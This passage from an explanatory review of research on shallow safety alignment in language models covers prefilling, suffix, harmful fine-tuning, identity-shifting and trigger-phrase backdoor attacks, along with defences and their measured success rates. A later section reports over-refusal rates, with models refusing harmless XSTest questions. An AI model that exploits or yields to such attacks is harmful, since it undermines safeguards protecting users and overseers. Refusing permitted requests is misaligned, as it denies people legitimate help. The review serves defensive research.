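On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this did about as well as recovery training. Prefilling attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, against 0.8 per cent for recovery training. That difference would be about one answer in 384 prompts, the number Bach and colleagues used elsewhere. Suffix attacks succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time, against 1.6 per cent for recovery training, but results varied between runs by more than that difference. The 1.6 per cent is far below the 19.0 per cent that Qi and colleagues measured on AdvBench, but their figure covers only their most successful attack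 runs.

The completion method worked less well on newer models. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 90.1 to 14.8 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 96.1 to 16.4 per cent on Qwen-3-8B, and only from 85.9 to 44.3 per cent on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Bach and colleagues compared the two methods only on Llama-2, and the 0.6 per cent that Fang and colleagues reported on Llama-3 is no reason to prefer the more complicated method.

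Another approach changes the order of the training examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used direct preference optimisation on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, ranked by difficulty. A pair counted as easy if the untrained model's own answer was already closer in meaning to the safe response. Training went through three stages from easy to hard, and within each stage the harder pairs came in gradually. After each stage, the current model became the new reference, and training penalised departures from it.

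The experiments started with three models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. Prefilling attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 41.6 per cent of the time after standard preference training and 29.1 per cent after the curriculum. The corresponding rates were 60.0 and 23.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and 34.2 and 15.3 per cent for Yi-1.5-9B.

Kumar and colleagues also measured depth by calculating how much training had lowered the log-probability of the actual next token at each position in an unsafe response. Unlike KL divergence, this measure shows whether training made a token more or less likely. Between positions 20 and 100, the log-probability fell by an average of 3.3 with standard training, making a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and by 9.0 with the curriculum, making it about 8,000 times less likely. So standard preference training also affects later tokens, as expected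 from a method that lowers the probability of whole harmful answers.

Yet prefilling still worked fairly often. Making one harmful wording less likely can shift probability to another, whereas recovery examples train the model on what to write instead. Renewing the reference point also lets the model drift further from where it started, which may explain part of the larger reduction. This drift can't explain all of the improved safety, because an older curriculum that renewed the reference point in the same way, but used a random order within stages, did worse against prefilling on all three models.

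### Using the early decision

A developer could also try to control the first few tokens instead of reducing their importance. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this with a single token in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. They collect a model's refusals, count how often each first token occurs, and draw the first token of every response from that distribution. This token is usually "I", which rules out openings such as "Sure", but the model can still refuse or help because "I" can begin either response.

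This small change has a large effect. On Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot with weak safeguards, the success rate of adversarial suffixes fell from 98 per cent to 0. Attacks that disguise the request's meaning remained more effective, with one falling only from 100 to 46 per cent. Gu and colleagues calculated these rates by searching for refusal phrases, so two people also read 50 supposedly harmless responses from each model and found no harmful continuations.

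The forced word also causes problems when a task requires a particular format. Even after the software had removed the introductory text, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a coding test fell from 72.0 to 63.4 per cent. Gu and colleagues call the loss extremely marginal, but a drop of 8.6 percentage points seems larger than that. The method also requires control over how the model starts its response, so it offers no protection when an attacker has that control.

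*ShallowDefend* replaces the single word with an explicit judgement. The model assesses what the user wants, writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision matches the conversation's known label, so no second model has to judge the reply. Against attacks spread over several messages, the average share of safe responses rose from 59.9 to 90.4 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1 to 93.4 per cent on Qwen3-8B. Human-written attacks remained harder to resist, with 58.5 and 75.2 per cent of responses safe on the two models respectively.

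The written decision does control the reply. Removing that line from the format did more damage than any other change the researchers tried, and overwriting it could make replies either safer or less safe. The second result is in tension with their claim to have removed the single point that attackers exploit. Anyone able to write the model's decision for it could still push it towards a harmful reply, although training made the replies more resistant. An early decision therefore works better with the ability to recover from a bad one, and Gu and colleagues likewise suggest combining their method with deeper safeguards.

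### Over-refusal and use in practice

A model can become safer by refusing too much, and the general benchmarks in the recovery-training experiments aren't designed to detect this. Recovery examples teach a model to break off when an answer looks harmful. The harmless examples beside them are ordinary instructions, and few have answers that merely look alarming, so the model could learn to break off harmless answers too. Llama-2-7B-Chat was already overcautious before this training. In Gu and colleagues' tests, it refused 41.2 per cent of the safe requests in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

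Researchers measured over-refusal directly for the other methods. Kumar and colleagues report refusal rates at or near zero on XSTest. Forcing the first token added one or two points for most models, but raised Gemma-2-9B-IT's rate from 12.0 to 20.8 per cent. *ShallowDefend* produced the largest increase. With the simple reward, Qwen3-8B's refusals of safe requests rose from 7.2 to 26.4 per cent on XSTest and from 15.6 to 56.8 per cent on a harder benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of "somewhat higher over-refusal".

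Developers rarely publish their safety training data, so outsiders mostly have to judge from a model's behaviour whether it has had recovery training. Qwen-3-8B came out in 2025, well after Qi and colleagues' preprint, yet it was the most vulnerable model in Bach and colleagues' prefilling test. Its developer, Alibaba, either left out recovery examples or used them to little effect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can more simply prevent prefilling by not letting users supply the start of a response, but that doesn't prevent attacks that use suffixes or repeated sampling.

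## Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

Unlike the attacks described so far, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI let customers train an aligned model further on their own examples, and anyone can do the same with a model whose weights are downloadable. In both cases, a few updates can be enough to remove the model's refusals.

### What fine-tuning changes

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate on the HEx-PHI benchmark rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two weight updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. At each token position, they recorded the training loss, the size of the gradient, and the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original aligned one. All three were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

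An aligned model assigns a very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, so the loss on those first few tokens is high during fine-tuning. The model already predicts the later tokens fairly well once it is given the opening, because safety training changed little beyond the first few tokens. Fine-tuning therefore has the strongest effect on the model's predictions for the first few tokens, where most of the protection is.

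Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety. After ten updates, the attack success rate was 22.1 per cent on Samsum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, and 13.6 per cent on a dataset for turning questions into database queries. After more than 600 updates, the rates had risen only to 25.5 and 14.9 per cent, so nearly all the harm came in the first ten updates.

The gradients were again largest at the first tokens, although none of this data concerns refusal. Qi and colleagues suggest that alignment training also taught the model stock openings for ordinary answers, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!". The new examples go straight to the answer, so the model predicts the first token badly, which produces large updates. These updates may also affect the refusal prefixes, which occupy the same positions. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but it remains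 a hypothesis. A direct test would be to put the stock opening back in front of every training answer and see whether the damage disappears.

### The constrained fine-tuning objective

If changes at the first tokens cause the loss of safety, then limiting those changes should prevent it. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual training loss with

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log [π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]),

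averaged over the training examples. Here π is the model in training, π_aligned is a frozen copy of the aligned model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The developer chooses βₜ, a positive number for each position t. A larger value holds the model closer to the aligned one.

The gradient shows how this works. Let Δ be the aligned model's log-probability of the training token minus the fine-tuned model's. The gradient at that position is the ordinary one multiplied by

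w = 2σ(βₜΔ).

At the start, the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and w is 1. As the model learns the token, Δ becomes negative and w shrinks. The loss includes the factor 2/βₜ to keep the gradient at its usual size until w shrinks, as Qi and colleagues note in their preprint.

If fine-tuning has made a token about 55 times as likely, Δ is −4, and w is 0.80 for a β of 0.1, 0.24 for a β of 0.5, and 0.0007 for a β of 2. w falls to one half once the token has become 3^(1/β) times as likely, which is a factor of 1.7 when β is 2, 9 when β is 0.5, and about 59,000 when β is 0.1. With a β of 0.1, a token can therefore climb from a probability of 0.001 to near certainty and still receive two-thirds of the normal push.

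As β approaches zero, the loss becomes the ordinary one plus a constant. For a very large β it approaches 2 × max(Δ, 0), which penalises making a training token less likely than before but does not reward making it more likely. Qi and colleagues prove that this limiting loss reaches its minimum only when the fine-tuned model's predictions match the original model's, provided that every token in the vocabulary can occur at that point in the data. At the minimum, no token is less likely than before, and since probabilities sum to 1, none can be more likely either. Real training sets offer only a few continuations of any given text, so the proof describes an ideal case. Qi and colleagues also derive the loss from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where βₜ is the strength of the penalty at position t.

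In the experiments, β was 0.5 at the first token, 2 at tokens two to five, and 0.1 at later tokens. The learning rate also rose gradually over the first ten updates, a common practice called warmup. Warmup matters here because w starts at 1 at every token, so the constraint has no effect until the model has changed.

### Results on Llama-2 and Gemma

Besides fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qi and colleagues tested two other attacks. Identity shifting trains the model to see itself as completely obedient. Backdoor poisoning trains it to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a trigger phrase. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning with the ordinary loss and with the constrained loss.

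| Training data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

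Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the constraint lowered Llama-2's scores mostly in mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 25.5 to 41.7 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 37.4 per cent with the constraint, which is a loss of about a quarter of the improvement. Scores for summaries and database queries were less than two points lower.

Gemma had no such loss, scoring 63.6 per cent with the constraint and 63.3 without it. But harmless data barely affected Gemma's safety even without the constraint, perhaps because its learning rate was a quarter of Llama-2's. Gemma's results are therefore evidence that the objective helps against deliberate attacks, but they can't show whether it prevents accidental damage.

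### Do the early positions matter?

Any loss that keeps a model close to its starting point might preserve safety, so Qi and colleagues tested whether the emphasis on early tokens helped by fine-tuning Llama-2 with the same β at every position.

| Setting | ASR, harmful examples | ASR, identity shifting | ASR, backdoor with trigger | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger at first five tokens | 4.6% | 8.1% | 10.9% | 37.4% |
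| β = 0.1 throughout | 86.2% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 throughout | 7.2% | 17.1% | 24.3% | 34.8% |
| β = 2 throughout | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The settings in the first two rows differ only at five token positions, and that difference accounts for almost all the protection against harmful examples. With β set to 2 at every position, the model was safest but scored only 2.1 per cent in mathematics. It had scored 25.5 per cent before any fine-tuning, so training under the strong constraint made it worse. The model may have ended up partway between its own way of writing solutions and the training set's.

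The middle setting is the fairest comparison. It was nearly as good against the harmful-examples attack but worse against the other two attacks and in mathematics, so concentrating the constraint at the start gives a better trade-off between safety and task performance. None of these runs applied the strong constraint to five later tokens instead, which would have been the cleanest control.

Much of the protection depends on the warmup. Without it, the constrained objective left an attack success rate of 29.1 per cent for harmful examples and 69.6 per cent for identity shifting. Warmup with the ordinary loss did not help against harmful examples (89.4 per cent) and helped only partly against identity shifting (44.8 per cent), so defending against these two attacks requires both the warmup and the constrained objective.

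With harmless data, however, warmup alone cut the ASR after training on summaries from 23.4 to 3.8 per cent, while the constraint alone left it at 23.1. After training on database queries, either one alone was enough to keep the ASR low. The low rates for harmless data in the results table are therefore weak evidence that protecting particular tokens helps, though they fit the idea that oversized early updates cause the accidental damage.

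Recovery training gives much less protection against hostile fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained model with the ordinary loss, the attack success rate was 55.2 per cent for harmful examples, 53.9 for identity shifting and 80.0 for the triggered backdoor. The model held up well on harmless data, with a rate of 2.1 per cent after fine-tuning on summaries. Adding the constrained objective and warmup reduced the rates for the three attacks to 5.2, 3.0 and 12.7 per cent, about the same as for the original model with the same treatment.

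### Limits and later comparisons

The objective works only if the defender runs the training. A company with a fine-tuning service can impose it on every customer, but someone who has downloaded the weights will use the ordinary loss. The objective also depends on the harm coming from changes to the first five tokens.

*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the objective protects much less when harmful content is not at fixed early positions. The paper's alternative compares the aligned model with a copy stripped of its safeguards. When the copy assigns a training token a far higher probability than the aligned model does, the loss stops the model from learning that token, whatever its position. The difference between the two models was still largest at the early tokens of harmful answers, which supports the shallow-alignment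 diagnosis even though the method doesn't rely on it.

Two other teams have tested the objective alongside their own defences. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's final internal state on a handful of harmful requests close to what it was before fine-tuning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) preserves the probabilities of about 50 words and word fragments typical of refusals, wherever they occur. Both teams mixed 10 per cent harmful data into ordinary tasks, whereas the rows from An and colleagues below come from training on harmful data alone. The table shows the share of harmful responses.

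| Test | Model | Ordinary loss | Constrained objective | Newer defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 87.8% | 25.2% | 2.1% |
| An and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B-IT | 91.5% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| An and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.1% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 25.1% | 5.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.3% | 10.9% | 9.3% |
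| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.5% | 61.3% | 1.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-it | 89.5% | 26.5% | 12.1% |

The objective helped in every case, though usually less than in the original paper. In Lu and colleagues' test, which ran for 20 passes through the data, it clearly beat three other established defences, whose average rates ranged from 52 to 63 per cent. Its weakest result was on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Wang and colleagues' test. Their Qwen result looks better than it is, because the same model still failed 80 per cent of the time on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, and the constraint prevented it from learning the task at all. Its GSM8K accuracy was 56.0 per cent after fine-tuning, compared with 56.6 before fine-tuning and 81.7 with the ordinary loss.

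Researchers proposing competing methods ran all of these tests, and they had little reason to tune β for each new model. For Llama-2, An and colleagues also report 25.2 per cent on harmful examples and 20.0 per cent after summaries, close to the 29.1 and 23.1 per cent that Qi and colleagues got without warmup. If An and colleagues left out the warmup, their results understate what the full method can do.

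### The geometric account

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain why fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety, without referring to token positions. They treat the model's weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions and fine-tuning as a path through it. Safety depends sharply on a few directions and hardly at all on the rest. An unrelated task should at first push the model almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, but Springer and colleagues argue that the path then bends towards them because the slope of the fine-tuning loss changes as the model moves. They call the combination of these three properties the Alignment Instability Condition.

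A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can harm safety even if it doesn't change the safety weight at first. Let u serve the new task and s serve safety, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be −u − cus for some small positive c. Gradient descent then changes u at the rate 1 + cs and s at the rate cu. At time 0, s doesn't change because u is 0, but early in training u grows to about t and s to about ct²/2. If the harm to safety is λs²/2, where λ measures how sharply safety depends on s, the harm is about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

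Springer and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this form for the early part of training. They measure harm as a fall in the log-probability of ideal responses, which need not track the ASR. They also assume that training follows the slope in infinitely small steps, so a lower learning rate only makes the model move more slowly along the same path. Yet in Qi and colleagues' runs, making the first ten of several hundred updates smaller removed most of the damage from fine-tuning on summaries. The size of the first steps must have caused much of that damage, and the theory leaves step size out.

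The experiments support part of the theory. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how far the weights moved in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, bad medical advice and risky financial advice moved the weights about as much as openly harmful data did, and ordinary tasks moved them less. This pattern mostly disappeared with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices instead of the full weights. Measuring the bending itself would have taken too much computation, so the theory's central claim remains untested.

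Both accounts can be true, since one locates the damage in the response and the other in the weights. Springer and colleagues contend that defences which rule out certain directions in advance must fail as the path of fine-tuning through the weights curves. That criticism applies less clearly to the constrained objective, which compares the model's predictions with the aligned model's at every update. However, it compares them only on the training examples, not on the harmful requests where refusals matter.

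Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) partly connect the two accounts in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples, which raised its attack success rate from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. In a version with extra safety training, they measured how sharply refusals depended on the weights in each layer. After fine-tuning, this sensitivity grew about elevenfold in part of the last layer, while the same measure for science questions barely changed. They conclude that the model still detects harmful requests internally, but that this detection no longer controls its output.

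Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying the last layer's state at the first response token from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing. But a model computes its next-token scores directly from that state, so the result was close to guaranteed. Supplying a refusal prefix cut the attack success rate of one damaged model from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent, but a prefix does much the same for a base model with no safety training to preserve. The fine-tuning also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent, so it harmed more than safety.

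The most useful finding is that refusals were easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to return the attack success rate to zero, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. This would make sense if the model could still recognize harmful requests internally, but shallow alignment would also explain it, because the model would only need to relearn its opening words.
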